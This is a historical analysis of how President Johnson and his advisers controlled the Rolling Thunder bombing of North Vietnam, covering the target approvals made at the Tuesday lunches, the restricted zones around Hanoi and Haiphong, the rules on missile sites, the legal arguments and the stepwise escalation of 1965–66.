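Johnson liked to review the targets over lunch on Tuesdays. The National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967) contains notes from interviews that May with Benjamin Read, who ran Rusk's secretariat, and William Bundy. Read said the lunch lasted about two hours and sometimes took place twice a week. The regular guests were Rusk, McNamara, the press secretary George Christian and Walt Rostow, who had replaced McGeorge Bundy as national security adviser in 1966. Richard Helms, the CIA director, sometimes came. They usually discussed about a dozen items, almost always including Vietnam, but also subjects such as missile defence, trade negotiations and Greece.

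According to Parks, each proposed target came on a single sheet of paper with an assessment under four headings:

- the military advantage of striking it;
- the risk to American aircraft and pilots;
- the estimated number of civilian casualties;
- the danger to people from third countries, such as the crews of Soviet ships.

The figures came from McNaughton's office. Everyone at the table graded each target against the four standards, and the grades were averaged. Johnson looked at the averages and then picked the targets himself.

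A plain average of the grades would have let high military value offset a high risk of killing civilians. Parks also writes that limiting civilian casualties became the main test for approval, so Johnson probably considered the grades but did not choose targets by them alone.

It is also uncertain how regularly the group graded targets. Parks cites no source for the practice. Thompson, who used Johnson's papers, describes McNamara presenting a list already agreed with the State Department, along with estimates of casualties and other risks, but mentions no grades. The written record is too thin to settle the matter. Read said nobody took notes at the lunches. According to the LBJ Library's (2025) guide to his papers, Tom Johnson, a White House press aide, began taking notes regularly in July 1967. His notes cover about 45 of the lunches, but he started more than two years after the bombing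 began.

General Wheeler was by law the senior military adviser, and he was one of the few officers Johnson liked, but according to Parks he attended an average of three lunches a quarter. If the group met every week, he missed more than three-quarters of the lunches. Thompson writes that Wheeler often relied on Colonel Robert Ginsburgh, the Joint Chiefs' liaison in Rostow's office, for news of the decisions, and that Ginsburgh tried for more than a year to get him invited but made little progress.

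In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dereliction of Duty*, H. R. McMaster argues that Johnson wanted the Joint Chiefs' tacit approval for decisions he had already made, and their uniforms to lend those decisions credibility, rather than their advice. Wheeler did take part in some detailed discussions later. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records him telling Johnson at the White House in 1968 that the Joint Chiefs had found two railway bridges and a siding to attack.

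### Orders down to the bomb load

Approval of a target came with instructions on how to attack it. The White House could set the date and time, the number of aircraft, the routes in and out, the weapons pilots could or could not use, and whether they could strike again if they missed. General Joseph Moore, who commanded the Air Force units in South Vietnam until mid-1966, later complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine that at first he could not send "a single airplane north" unless his orders specified its bomb load, the size of the flight and the time over the target. If weather prevented an attack at the set time, he had to cancel it and start the process again.

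The June 1966 raids on the main oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong show how slow and detailed targeting decisions could be. The Joint Chiefs proposed a systematic attack on North Vietnam's oil storage in November 1965. In late March 1966 McNamara came to support striking seven of the nine sites they recommended, but at the lunch on 28 March Johnson postponed a decision because of political turmoil in South Vietnam.

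Johnson decided in favour of the raid around the end of May. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, urged him to reconsider, and Rusk cabled from Europe to ask for a delay until Chester Ronning, a Canadian envoy, had visited Hanoi. Ronning came back with no sign that Hanoi was interested in talks. On 22 June Sharp received orders to strike at first light on the 24th. Bad weather delayed the raid by a day, and then Washington cancelled it because the plan had leaked to the press.

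Just before eight in the morning on 28 June, McNamara telephoned Johnson to ask for permission to strike that evening. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the call describes Johnson as hesitant. He considered waiting until 1 July, because the raid might affect events planned for 30 June, including his trip to the Midwest. He also asked what would happen if a bomb hit a Soviet tanker in Haiphong harbour, which McNamara thought unlikely. Aircraft struck the depots on 29 June, more than seven months after the Joint Chiefs' proposal. By then North Vietnam had dispersed much of its fuel.

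The White House attached eight conditions to the raid, as Parks lists them:

- fly only in the best weather, with good visibility and no cloud;
- use experienced Rolling Thunder pilots as far as possible;
- stress the need to avoid civilian casualties when briefing them;
- attack along a single line that avoids populated areas;
- jam the enemy's missile and gun radars as much as possible, so that pilots are less distracted and bomb more accurately;
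- use the most precise weapons that suit the mission;
- keep the risk to foreigners and their ships to a minimum;
- attack missile and gun sites only if they are outside populated areas.

A careful air commander might have given several of these orders anyway, because good visibility and experienced pilots made the bombs more likely to hit the tanks. But a single line of attack helped gunners predict the next aircraft's approach, and the orders barred pilots from suppressing guns and missiles firing at them from built-up areas. Sharp had assured Washington that the strikes would cause fewer than fifty civilian casualties. The conditions were meant to hold him to roughly that figure, and they shifted some of the risk to American aircrew.

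### Longer approvals

In the first months Johnson approved perhaps a dozen targets a week, and usually fewer. If aircraft did not strike a target within the week, the approval lapsed and McNamara had to ask again. Heavy cloud covered North Vietnam in March 1965 and the fighters could not bomb well through it, so approvals could easily expire before an attack.

The approval periods then became longer. Van Staaveren's official Air Force history, *Gradual Failure* (2002), dates the first two-week bombing cycles to mid-1965. That September, Johnson approved some targets indefinitely for the first time. In 1966 five programmes, Rolling Thunder 48 to 52, replaced the short lists, and each lasted one to four months. Commanders now had more time to wait for clear skies, although many approvals still had strict time limits. The change may also have made the raids less predictable. Parks argues that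 the weekly packages had helped North Vietnam's few missile crews set ambushes along the bombers' expected routes.

Looser timing could cause trouble for the diplomats. On 1 and 2 December 1966, American aircraft bombed targets around Hanoi while Washington was exploring talks through Warsaw. William Bundy said in an interview that he and Rusk were boarding a plane when they heard, and implied that the news surprised them. He called it the only military action that might have crossed a diplomatic line without anyone realising. He did not explain how it happened. Even though Rusk's department had reviewed the targets, a programme that ran for weeks, with the weather determining the day of each strike, would make it more likely that bombing coincided with talks.

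### How much of the bombing did Washington control?

Parks's own figures show that Johnson did not choose every target, although accounts of the war sometimes suggest he did. Of about 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, only about 1,000, or less than 1 per cent, went against the 22 fixed targets that the White House authorised that year. Each target received roughly 45 sorties. Parks assigns the rest to the armed reconnaissance campaign, with two-thirds of the strikes in the southern part of the country. His total is larger than Thompson's count of 81,051 attack sorties, probably because it includes some supporting flights, but even on Thompson's count the fixed targets received only a little over 1 per cent.

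The balance had been different at first. Thompson writes that Johnson had personally approved more than 200 targets by the end of 1966. If he approved only 22 of those in 1966, he must have approved most of them in the first ten months of the campaign. According to Project CHECO, the Air Force began to shift from fixed targets towards armed reconnaissance in August 1965. By mid-July it had few fixed targets left in the south, where aircraft had hit 91 of the 117 on the list, compared with only 18 of 132 in the north.

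Nobody in Washington knew which truck or ferry a pilot would attack on an armed reconnaissance flight. Seventh Air Force in Saigon issued daily orders to its wings, and the crews searched the routes. According to Thompson, major bridges, such as the one at Thanh Hoa, were separate targets, while smaller ones belonged to a stretch of road or railway that Johnson could open as a whole. Pilots could then bomb the smaller bridges without asking again. Parks writes, less precisely, that every bridge needed White House approval.

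Washington still decided how far north these flights could go, kept them out of the zones around the main cities and barred attacks in heavily populated places. In February and March 1966 it also capped the effort at 300 sorties a day. Officers in the field added their own restrictions. According to Parks, commanders quickly came to treat the instruction to *avoid* targets in populated areas as a ban because they feared the consequences of an incident.

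Johnson closely controlled the targets his commanders most wanted, but he did not manage the air war sortie by sortie. His control over those targets left a very large number of aircraft looking for trucks. An Air Force pilot wrote to Senator Stuart Symington that he expected to risk his life for his country but resented doing it in a multimillion-dollar aircraft to bomb "an empty barracks or a bus". The pilot was later lost on his seventy-seventh mission while attacking a single truck.

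### The case for control and the officers' complaint

Johnson kept the decisions to himself mainly because one bomb in the wrong place could have consequences far beyond Vietnam. His question about the tanker was reasonable. Soviet ships unloaded at Haiphong, and a pilot or a general in Saigon was in no position to judge how Moscow would react if one of them sank. Another of the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records that in January 1966, when Johnson's advisers were discussing whether to resume bombing after a pause, George Ball wanted great care around Hanoi and Haiphong so that any escalation would clearly come from the other side.

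The Pentagon Papers conclude that the civilians apparently accepted the military's view that a gradual campaign would put less pressure on Hanoi. But they feared that all-out bombing would lead to a wider war, have unacceptable political consequences, and send a signal out of all proportion to their limited aims.

William Bundy defended the informal lunches on similar grounds. He said the war might end the next day or spread to China, so it needed a fluid system. Read was less satisfied. He thought the men at the table were tired and too comfortable with one another, and that Johnson probably heard fewer opposing arguments than he had when McGeorge Bundy was deliberately collecting them.

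The most influential hearing of the officers' complaint took place in August 1967, before a Senate subcommittee led by John Stennis, a Democrat from Mississippi. In its report, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints as *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), the subcommittee said that "overly restrictive controls" and gradualism had "shackled the true potential of airpower".

The complaint was stronger against some of Washington's controls than others. Johnson had good reason to decide whether aircraft should bomb a depot beside a harbour full of foreign ships. It is much harder to see why Washington needed to decide how many bombs each aircraft carried or to make Moore start again when cloud covered a target. Those rules slowed the airmen and limited their flexibility, and they gave Johnson little extra protection against a wider war.

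Parks also objects on legal grounds. McNamara's general counsel had cleared the original 94 targets as lawful, but after that, he writes, neither McNamara nor the White House sought advice on what the law of war allowed. McNaughton, who had no experience in this field of law, declined to consult the Pentagon's specialists. The law forbids attacks that cause civilian casualties excessive in relation to the military purpose. The White House began with a stricter aim, to minimise casualties, and in practice came to approve only targets where it expected minimum casualties. It also applied this test to each target separately, whereas Parks argues that the law generally judges a campaign as a whole.

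Johnson was free to apply a stricter test than the law required, and he had political reasons to do so, but it ruled out targets that his own lawyers had cleared. On 18 December 1967 he moved closer to the legal standard, writing that he wanted to strike the remaining targets of significant military value if they "would not involve excessive civilian casualties". Three and a half months later he stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam.

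## Where were the restricted zones, and what did they protect?

Johnson kept three parts of North Vietnam largely closed to American bombers: the areas around Hanoi and Haiphong, and a strip along the Chinese border. By the start of 1967, each city had two circles around it. In the outer circle, the restricted zone, aircraft could attack a fixed target only with specific White House approval. In the inner circle, the prohibited zone, approval was rarer and never covered a repeat attack.

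The outer circles date from August 1965 and the inner ones from December 1966, twenty-one months after the first raid, though accounts of the campaign often describe all these zones as if they had existed from the start. The distances below are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Zone | Size | Start | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phuc Yen airfield | 10-mile radius | July 1965 | No strikes |
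| Hanoi restricted zone | 30-mile radius | August 1965 | No armed reconnaissance; fixed targets only with specific approval, and few repeat attacks |
| Haiphong restricted zone | 10-mile radius | August 1965 | Same as the Hanoi restricted zone |
| Chinese border buffer | 30 miles deep in the west, 25 in the east | August 1965 | No armed reconnaissance; targets off limits |
| Hanoi prohibited zone | 10-mile radius | December 1966 | Attacks only with the president's specific approval, renewed each time |
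| Haiphong prohibited zone | 4-mile radius | December 1966 | Same as the Hanoi prohibited zone |

Parks and Drake (1992) give the sizes of the circles but not their dates. Drake, an Air Force officer who flew in F-4 fighters, adds in the thesis *The Rules of Defeat* that pilots could fly over a restricted zone but not over a prohibited one.

Fixed targets anywhere in the country already needed Washington's approval, so the outer circles mattered most for armed reconnaissance. Within 30 miles of Hanoi, a pilot who found a truck convoy could not attack it.

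### How the boundaries moved

The 30-mile circle relaxed an earlier limit, a 40-mile restricted zone that was in place around Hanoi and Haiphong in July 1965. That date comes from Van Staaveren's *USAF Plans and Operations* (1968), a classified study written for the Air Force during the war. Van Staaveren writes that crews dropping leaflets on the two cities that month had to release them at a distance and rely on the wind.

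The Joint Chiefs wanted much smaller restricted zones. On 18 January 1966 they proposed a radius of 10 miles for Hanoi and Phuc Yen and 4 miles for Haiphong, with a 20-mile border buffer. Johnson accepted none of this when he resumed the bombing at the end of the month. On 8 November Wheeler asked again for the 10-mile and 4-mile limits. Both distances were later used for the prohibited zones, which were added inside the larger restricted zones and did not replace them.

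The Press' *Bombs Nearer to Hanoi* (1966), a United Press International story that the New Zealand newspaper printed on 19 August, reported a relaxation that is hard to reconcile with the official record. "Reliable sources" in Saigon said that pilots could now attack trucks, barges and railway cars as close as five miles from Hanoi, where the limit had been 30. Until then, according to the story, pilots inside the 30-mile circle could hit only specified targets such as missile and radar sites, bridges, fuel stores and anti-aircraft guns. The story added that truck drivers had noticed this restriction and that the roads near the capital were crowded with traffic.

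According to Van Staaveren, the bombing programme that began on 9 July 1966 still kept armed reconnaissance out of the 30-mile circle. Wheeler's request in November would also have made little sense if pilots had been free to go within five miles since August. The newspaper's sources may have been describing a brief or partial exception, or they may have been wrong.

The United States drew the inner circles after a diplomatic embarrassment. On 13 and 14 December 1966, American aircraft attacked a vehicle depot about five miles south of Hanoi and the Yen Vien railway yard about six miles north-east of the city. North Vietnam and the Soviet Union said that bombs had hit residential areas, killing or wounding 100 civilians, and had damaged foreign embassies, including China's. The American command in Saigon said its aircraft had hit only military targets. North Vietnam had fired more than a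 hundred missiles over the two days, and the State Department suggested that these had caused the damage when they fell, though it conceded that some bombs might have gone astray.

The crews' accounts make stray bombs likely. One flight attacking the railway yard had trouble finding it because of cloud and a MiG attack, and thought its bombs might have landed to the south-west. Another flight could not see the yard.

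On 23 December Sharp barred his commanders from attacking anything within 10 miles of the centre of Hanoi until further notice. The chronology in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, describes the ban as a response to worldwide criticism and records "a similar zone for Haiphong".

### What lay inside

The restricted zone around Hanoi, a 30-mile circle, covered about 9,700 square kilometres. The 10-mile circle inside it covered about 1,080, as did the restricted zone around Haiphong, part of which was sea. Together the two restricted zones took up at most 7 per cent of North Vietnam.

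The restricted areas were small but held much of what the Joint Chiefs most wanted to bomb. In April 1966 a study group under Brigadier General Jammie Philpott counted 236 numbered targets on the Chiefs' list, of which aircraft had hit 134. Of the other 102, 70 lay in the two restricted zones or the border buffer. Outside the north-east, aircraft had struck 86 per cent of the listed targets.

Haiphong's port was the most important protected site, because North Vietnam made few of its own weapons and imported much of what it needed by sea. A fuel depot two miles north-west of the city held an estimated 40 per cent of the country's oil storage and 95 per cent of its equipment for unloading oil. Haiphong also had two power plants and a cement works. Around Hanoi there were supply depots, railway workshops, a machine-tool plant and the yard at Yen Vien, where three railway lines met, two of them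 linked to China. The buffer along the Chinese border covered the railways and roads where they entered North Vietnam, so supplies could travel at least 25 miles into the country before pilots could attack them.

Johnson approved raids inside the zones one target at a time, beginning with the oil depots in June 1966. But Thompson writes that after eighteen months of bombing, the port, the capital and the airfields were still largely unscathed.

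### The rules on missile sites

On 5 April 1965, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the first launch site being built for Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. By late July there were five sites, in a rough ring within 20 miles of Hanoi. The Joint Chiefs and Sharp asked to bomb them before they could fire. McNamara refused, Van Staaveren writes, partly because most of the bombing was still far to the south and partly because he feared killing Soviet or Chinese technicians. McNaughton did not expect the missiles to be used. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, wrote in his memoir that McNaughton called them "just a political ploy by the Russians to appease Hanoi".

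On 24 July a missile brought down an F-4. Three days later 46 fighter-bombers, flying as low as 50 feet, attacked the two sites suspected of firing it and nearby barracks. Six aircraft were lost, and rescuers recovered only one pilot. Photographs showed that one site contained a dummy missile and the other was empty. Project CHECO thought the dummy might have been a trap.

Officials described these two sites as outside the Hanoi sanctuary, although they were only 20 to 23 miles west of the city, well within a circle of 30 or 40 miles. In the summer of 1965, the area where missile sites were safe was therefore smaller than the area closed to ordinary bombing. The five sites closer to Hanoi remained exempt from attack, and for a time American aircraft could not even watch them.

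Parks describes the rules that applied later:

- in a prohibited zone, pilots could not attack missile sites;
- in a restricted zone, they could attack a site that was preparing to fire, if it was outside a populated area;
- in a populated area, they could attack only a site that was already firing at them.

During 1965 and early 1966 they also needed photographs showing that a site was occupied. This was rarely practical, because the missile crews kept changing sites. The Joint Chiefs repeatedly asked permission to attack the whole missile system, and Johnson never gave it.

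The distances made the first rule dangerous for pilots. An SA-2 had a range of 17 miles, so a launcher at the edge of Hanoi's prohibited zone, 10 miles from the centre, could hit an aircraft 27 miles from the centre, close to the outer boundary of the restricted zone. Six launchers spaced evenly around that edge would cover every point within almost 25 miles of the city, or more than two-thirds of the restricted zone. Pilots with permission to bomb a depot in that area would have flown within range of missiles they could not attack. At Haiphong, a launcher at the edge of the 4-mile prohibited zone could hit aircraft 11 miles beyond the restricted zone.

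Few of the missiles hit anything. A Joint Staff study in March 1966 attributed only 16 of 199 aircraft losses over North Vietnam to them. The missiles did more harm by making pilots who preferred to approach at 25,000 to 30,000 feet come in at 12,000 to 15,000, where their aircraft used more fuel and were within range of the guns. The same study found that the loss rate in the north-east was six times higher than in the rest of the country.

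### Guns in villages, MiGs on runways

Parks argues that North Vietnam learned the American rules and placed its defences to exploit them. Missile crews and gunners set up in or beside populated areas whenever they could. He thought the North Vietnamese cared more about shielding these positions from attack than about putting them right next to the targets they defended. Convoys parked in residential streets, and John Colvin, the British consul-general in Hanoi, saw military supplies stored around foreign embassies. One American pilot described many anti-aircraft guns firing from a hospital at Viet Tri.

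North Vietnam may have concentrated missiles around Hanoi for reasons other than the American restrictions. Any government would defend its capital and main port first, and the first five sites were there before the 30-mile circle existed. Guns in hospitals and convoys in residential streets are stronger evidence that North Vietnam exploited the restrictions, because they are much harder to explain otherwise.

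The airfields had similar protection. The Joint Chiefs first recommended bombing them in November 1964 and had recommended it eleven times by March 1966. They received permission to bomb only three small ones, at Vinh, Dong Hoi and Dien Bien Phu. Project CHECO reports that Phuc Yen had 66 fighters and eight light bombers by August 1965. American pilots who wanted to fight MiGs had to wait near the airfields for them to take off, and the North Vietnamese parked some of the aircraft in neighbouring villages. Drake describes a flight that had to pass over Gia Lam, Hanoi's international airport, on its way to a railway bridge. Guns and missiles at the airport fired at the planes all the way in. The rules barred the pilots from firing back, and one of them was killed.

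Washington also forbade attacks on dikes, dams, locks and hydroelectric plants. Earth dikes kept the rivers from flooding the densely populated Red River delta, and North Vietnam repeatedly accused the Americans of bombing the dikes to flood it. Parks denies any such plan. He thinks some damage came from bombs that pilots jettisoned under attack, some from missiles falling back to earth, and some from the vibration of guns mounted on the dikes. He writes that the North Vietnamese put more guns and fuel drums on the dikes as Washington promised more firmly not to bomb them.

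The ban on locks and dams may have been looser than the one on dikes. An Air Force tally of targets hit by March 1966 has a category that includes locks and dams. That November, Wheeler asked to attack four locks because he wanted to stop the boats that used them, not to flood farmland.

### Why Washington drew the lines

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* explains the zones as a way to keep Chinese and Soviet forces out of the war. Parks believes the circles around the cities were mainly meant to reduce civilian casualties. Both explanations are right for some of the zones.

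The border buffer makes sense only as a precaution against war with China. At the cruising speed of the F-4 escorts used in July 1965, a fighter would cross 25 miles in about three minutes, so a small navigational error could take it into Chinese airspace. On 11 July, Hanoi and Beijing accused American aircraft of entering Chinese airspace near Lao Cai, which Washington denied.

At Haiphong, American officials worried mainly about Soviet shipping. In December 1965 the CIA thought that bombing the oil depots there was unlikely to provoke Chinese intervention, but warned that Moscow might attack American reconnaissance aircraft or interfere with access to West Berlin, especially if a bomb hit a Soviet ship. In February 1967 the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, warned that the Soviets would react extremely badly if the United States mined the harbour.

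Civilian deaths and their political effects weighed more heavily around Hanoi. The events of December 1966 suggest this, since the prohibited zone followed accusations of civilian deaths and there was no new threat from Moscow or Beijing. American public opinion also mattered. Drake reports that Johnson once asked how long it would take 500,000 angry Americans to climb the White House wall if he bombed and blockaded Hanoi and Haiphong.

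Parks doubts that fear of a wider war explains much. He thinks such a war was not a serious danger after 1965, if it ever had been, and that Johnson cared more about protecting his domestic programmes. The CIA's estimate supports him on China, but it doesn't show that the Soviet risk was negligible.

### Did the law of war require the zones?

Parks finds a legal basis for only one of the White House's prohibitions, the ban on attacking coastal fishing boats. He defines a lawful target as any object that contributes to the enemy's war effort and whose destruction would give the attacker a military advantage. Power stations, railways, ports and even government offices can qualify. Such a target remains lawful wherever it stands, including inside a restricted zone.

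The 1949 Geneva Convention on civilians, which North Vietnam had joined, prohibits a country from using the presence of civilians to make a place immune from attack. Parks argues that if gunners set up in a village, the defender alone is responsible for villagers killed when aircraft attack the guns. He also argues that civilians who fired at aircraft, or who carried military supplies south and repaired the roads, were taking part in the war and lost their protection while they did so. A hospital used as a gun position could lose its protection after a warning and a reasonable time to remove the guns, but pilots under fire could defend themselves at once.

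The United States could have used this procedure without dropping a bomb. Parks suggests publishing photographs of the guns and demanding their removal, and Johnson seems to have had little to lose by trying. Parks complains that Washington instead denied North Vietnam's accusations about hospitals and dikes and left the military use of those places largely unchallenged.

Parks makes a strong case that the law did not compel Johnson to spare Hanoi. His case is much weaker as a reason to bomb more, since Johnson was free to spare more civilians than the law required. Parks himself calls this humanitarianism "laudable" and accepts that commanders must make a good-faith effort to limit civilian deaths, as far as the safety of their own forces allows. Holding Hanoi legally responsible for a gun in a village would not have protected the people living beside it, who probably had no say in where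 it was placed.

It also would not have solved Johnson's political problem. Foreign governments and American voters were unlikely to judge a raid by the rules on shielding, and a lawful strike could still sink a Soviet ship. Parks claims that the campaign would undoubtedly have ended in America's favour if Washington had taken and followed legal advice. Legal analysis cannot establish this, because the outcome depended on how Hanoi would have responded.

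At least one senior civilian official came to think the restraint was excessive. In February 1966 Harold Brown, the secretary of the Air Force, publicly defended limited bombing, warning that the other side would be more likely to escalate if the United States appeared to be trying to destroy North Vietnam. But on 4 March 1968, according to Parks, he proposed bombing military targets in the North "without the present scrupulous concern for collateral civilian damage and casualties".

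## How did the list of permitted targets widen, and what did each step signal?

Johnson widened the bombing in steps. American aircraft began with an ammunition depot in March 1965 and did not bomb Phuc Yen, the main MiG airfield near Hanoi, until October 1967. Johnson cut the bombing back sharply in March 1968 and ended it that autumn. He and his advisers meant most of the increases to warn Hanoi that worse would follow. But cloud over the targets, peace missions, crises in Saigon and pressure from Congress also affected the timing of the steps, and sometimes the steps themselves.

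| Date | New targets or limits | Intended message | What else shaped the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March 1965 | Ammunition depot and naval base | American resolve | Attempted coup in Saigon, weather |
| 19 March 1965 | Weekly raids, soon mainly on supply routes | Steady pressure | Taylor's complaints, an Army report |
| 20 April 1965 | Levelling off | Hanoi can still save its industry | Shift to the ground war |
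| 13–18 May 1965 | Pause | A chance to respond | Calls for talks |
| 24 December 1965–31 January 1966 | Pause | A last chance before heavier bombing | American opinion |
| 29 June 1966 | Main oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong | The protected areas are no longer safe | Unrest in South Vietnam, peace missions, weather, press leak |
| 13–14 December 1966 | Vehicle depot and railway yard near Hanoi | No distinct message on record | Earlier approvals, probably weather |
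| 10 March 1967 | Thai Nguyen steelworks | The war will cost Hanoi its industry | Failed talks, weather |
| 20–24 April 1967 | Haiphong power plants, MiG airfields | Pressure will keep rising | Weather, military requests |
| 9 August 1967 | Sixteen targets, six in Hanoi's prohibited zone | Unclear | Stennis hearings |
| October 1967 | Phuc Yen airfield | Probably a price for refusing talks | Military requests |
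| 31 March 1968 | No bombing in most of the North | Willingness to talk | Tet Offensive, American politics, weather |
| 31 October 1968 | No bombing in the North | A concession for wider talks | Coming election |

### From two targets to a weekly programme

Diplomacy, as well as the attempted coup in Saigon and the weather, slowed the start of the campaign. Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing whether to revive the 1954 Geneva conference, and Washington feared that a raid would wreck the effort. The next strikes after those of 2 March came on 14 and 15 March, when more than 100 American and 24 South Vietnamese aircraft hit two targets.

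Taylor, exasperated by the slow start, asked for several weeks of bombing that would move relentlessly north, according to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*. General Harold Johnson, the Army chief of staff, toured South Vietnam that month and returned with 21 recommendations, including heavier and more frequent strikes. The president accepted most of them on 15 March, and the weekly programme started four days later.

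On 29 March the Viet Cong bombed the American embassy in Saigon. Sharp proposed a spectacular raid on the North in retaliation. Johnson refused, although in February he had answered attacks on American bases within about a day. An official in Hanoi comparing these cases could not easily have told whether the bombing still depended on what the Viet Cong did.

McNamara called the Honolulu conference of 20 April mainly to settle a dispute about troops. Taylor resented Washington's eagerness to send combat units to South Vietnam beyond what Johnson had approved at the start of the month. The officials also agreed to hold the bombing at what the study calls a "plateau". Taylor and Sharp had wanted it to intensify steadily in February and March, but both now accepted repeated strikes at about the existing level. Seven weeks after the first raid, the officials running the campaign had stopped relying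 on a visible increase each week. They planned to break the other side's will by denying it victory, mostly by fighting in the South.

The bombing kept growing anyway. *The Air War in North Vietnam* reports that by midsummer aircraft were striking ten or twelve targets from the Joint Chiefs' list each week, up from one or two. They flew about 900 sorties a week, four or five times as many as at the start. The northern limit of the bombing had moved from the 19th parallel to the 20th, and then to 20°30′ N.

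By then they had also hit bridges, railway yards, and some smaller oil stores and power plants, all outside the protected areas. Calling the oil raids of June 1966 and the power-plant raids of 1967 "firsts" can therefore be misleading, because they were new mainly in where the targets were.

### A secret pause and a summer of second thoughts

Johnson stopped the bombing on 13 May 1965 and resumed it on the 18th. He did not expect Hanoi to respond. He said he wanted "to clear a path either toward restoration of peace or toward increased military action", depending on how the communists reacted. He was under growing pressure to halt the bombing, but he announced neither the pause nor its end.

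Rusk told the Soviet ambassador in Washington that the United States would watch for a reduction in attacks in South Vietnam. In Moscow, the North Vietnamese embassy returned the American note, apparently unopened, and the Soviet foreign ministry refused to pass it on. Hanoi learned the note's contents through other channels, but its leaders had only five days to agree on an answer and consult the National Liberation Front, Moscow and Beijing. *The Air War in North Vietnam* judges that expecting a meaningful reply so quickly "was to expect the impossible".

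In July McNamara briefly came close to the Joint Chiefs' position. His draft of 1 July proposed mining Haiphong and the other harbours, destroying the road and rail bridges from China, and attacking fighter airfields and missile sites where necessary. After a week in Vietnam he dropped most of this, keeping the mines only as a possible "severe reprisal". The study suggests he may have heard that Johnson would not accept such a drastic escalation.

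On 30 July McNamara set out the principles that governed the bombing for the rest of the year. He wrote that the pressure on Hanoi depended on "the credible threat of future destruction", regardless of the current level of bombing. He also wanted to make it politically easy for North Vietnam's leaders to negotiate and to avoid raids that risked war with China or the Soviet Union.

The list gained a few new fixed targets a week, mostly connected with transport. Armed reconnaissance spread north and west of Hanoi as far as the buffer zone along the Chinese border. It stayed out of the north-east quadrant, the area north of 21°N and east of 106°E that contained Hanoi, Haiphong and the main routes from China.

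Even a well-informed American could find these steps hard to interpret. Senator Howard Cannon sat on a committee that McNamara briefed in secret. In August he noticed that aircraft had struck at least one power station and asked McNamara whether the policy had changed. McNamara replied that about 95 per cent of that week's sorties against fixed targets were going to depots, barracks and similar places, and only one or two per cent to the power plant.

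### The 37-day pause

McNamara pressed for a much longer pause that autumn. In a memorandum of 30 November, he argued that Johnson had to prepare American and foreign opinion for a larger war and that North Vietnam should have a face-saving chance to stop. McNaughton had already described the bombing programme, pauses included, as a "ratchet", a device that eases tension between turns and then tightens further.

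Rusk at first opposed a pause in the bombing because he thought it was an important bargaining tool that Washington would waste if Hanoi gave nothing in return. McNaughton answered that the United States could pause any number of times, and that the arguments against doing so would get weaker each time. By 6 December the State Department supported a pause. Henry Cabot Lodge, Taylor's successor as ambassador in Saigon, still objected because of the effect on South Vietnamese politics, and Westmoreland and Sharp soon urged Johnson to resume the bombing.

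Before the pause began, McNaughton wrote down four conditions for not resuming:

- North Vietnam had to stop infiltrating the South and directing the war there;
- it had to start withdrawing the people it had already sent;
- the Viet Cong had to stop their attacks;
- the Viet Cong had to stop interfering with the Saigon government across most of the country.

McNaughton admitted that this meant "capitulation by a Communist force which is far from beaten". If Washington stated its terms clearly, Hanoi would know exactly how to avoid more bombing, but the public might ridicule the terms. He recommended blurring them to win public support, and accepted that this made Hanoi less likely to agree.

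This is unusually direct evidence that officials considered deliberately blurring a signal. Schelling's theory required Hanoi to know what would stop the pain. In December 1965, one of the few people in government who had discussed Vietnam with Schelling recommended obscuring that signal for the sake of opinion at home.

The bombing stopped on 24 December. Four days later Rusk told Lodge that Johnson was thinking of continuing the pause until about 5 or 6 January, and that Washington did not expect a significant response from Hanoi. The main reasons for extending it were diplomatic and domestic. A Harris poll had found that 59 per cent of Americans favoured a pause, and that 61 per cent favoured heavier bombing if the pause produced nothing.

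In January the Joint Chiefs asked to resume the bombing with "a sharp blow". William Bundy wanted two or three quiet weeks first, so that the pause would not look like a pretext for escalation. Johnson resumed on 31 January without striking any spectacular target. He had offered Hanoi a last chance before heavier bombing, but he did not attack the oil depots for another five months. The delay made the pause look more sincere but probably made the threat of escalation less believable.

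### Oil, June 1966

The Joint Chiefs' case for bombing the oil depots gained support in March 1966, when a CIA report blamed the restrictions for the poor results so far. The agency estimated that the rules had shielded almost 80 per cent of North Vietnam's modern industry and 75 per cent of its people, and recommended treating "the will of the regime as a target system". In May Rostow added that when the Allies bombed Germany's oil in the Second World War, shortages appeared sooner than the size of its reserves suggested, because much of the fuel was already committed to particular users.

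The fuel depots appealed to Washington for two reasons. Officials could justify the raids as interdiction, since trucks and boats needed fuel. Bombing the edges of Hanoi and Haiphong would also suggest that the protected areas were disappearing and that the factories there might be next.

The turmoil in South Vietnam that held up the decision began in March, when Prime Minister Nguyen Cao Ky dismissed General Nguyen Chanh Thi, who commanded the northern provinces. Buddhist monks began protesting, and dissidents soon dominated much of the country's north and centre. Some called for negotiations with the National Liberation Front. The crisis returned in May, and approval of Johnson's performance fell from 68 per cent in March to 54 per cent. Foreign leaders were also proposing talks almost continuously, and Johnson did not want to appear to sabotage them.

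Staff papers suggest that the raids were originally planned for 10 June. Rusk's request for a delay, bad weather and a press leak pushed them back to 29 June. On 24 June, Philip Geyelin of the *Wall Street Journal* learned of the decision, and a Dow Jones news wire carried the main details. Washington then cancelled the raids because forewarned defenders could shoot down more aircraft, but planning continued, and the cancellation may have been partly a cover.

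These raids took place in June 1966, though some accounts date them to June 1965. The American press reported on them five days beforehand, so anyone in Hanoi who followed it could have known about this important new signal in advance.

In July Johnson made the "strangulation" of North Vietnam's oil system the campaign's first priority. By 4 September, with no serious fuel shortage in sight, new orders shifted the emphasis to wearing down men, supplies and equipment.

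### Hanoi, December 1966

That autumn McNamara recommended stabilising the air war, while the Joint Chiefs asked for a "sharp knock" against the North. Johnson sided with McNamara in November. A month later American aircraft carried out heavy strikes near Hanoi under existing approvals. These led to accusations of civilian deaths and then to the prohibited zones. Nothing suggests that Johnson timed the strikes as a signal to Hanoi.

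From Hanoi's perspective, the sequence ran counter to the theory of coercion. The bombing moved closer to the capital while contacts through Poland appeared promising, then moved away after an international outcry, though North Vietnam had conceded nothing.

### Steel, electricity and airfields, 1967

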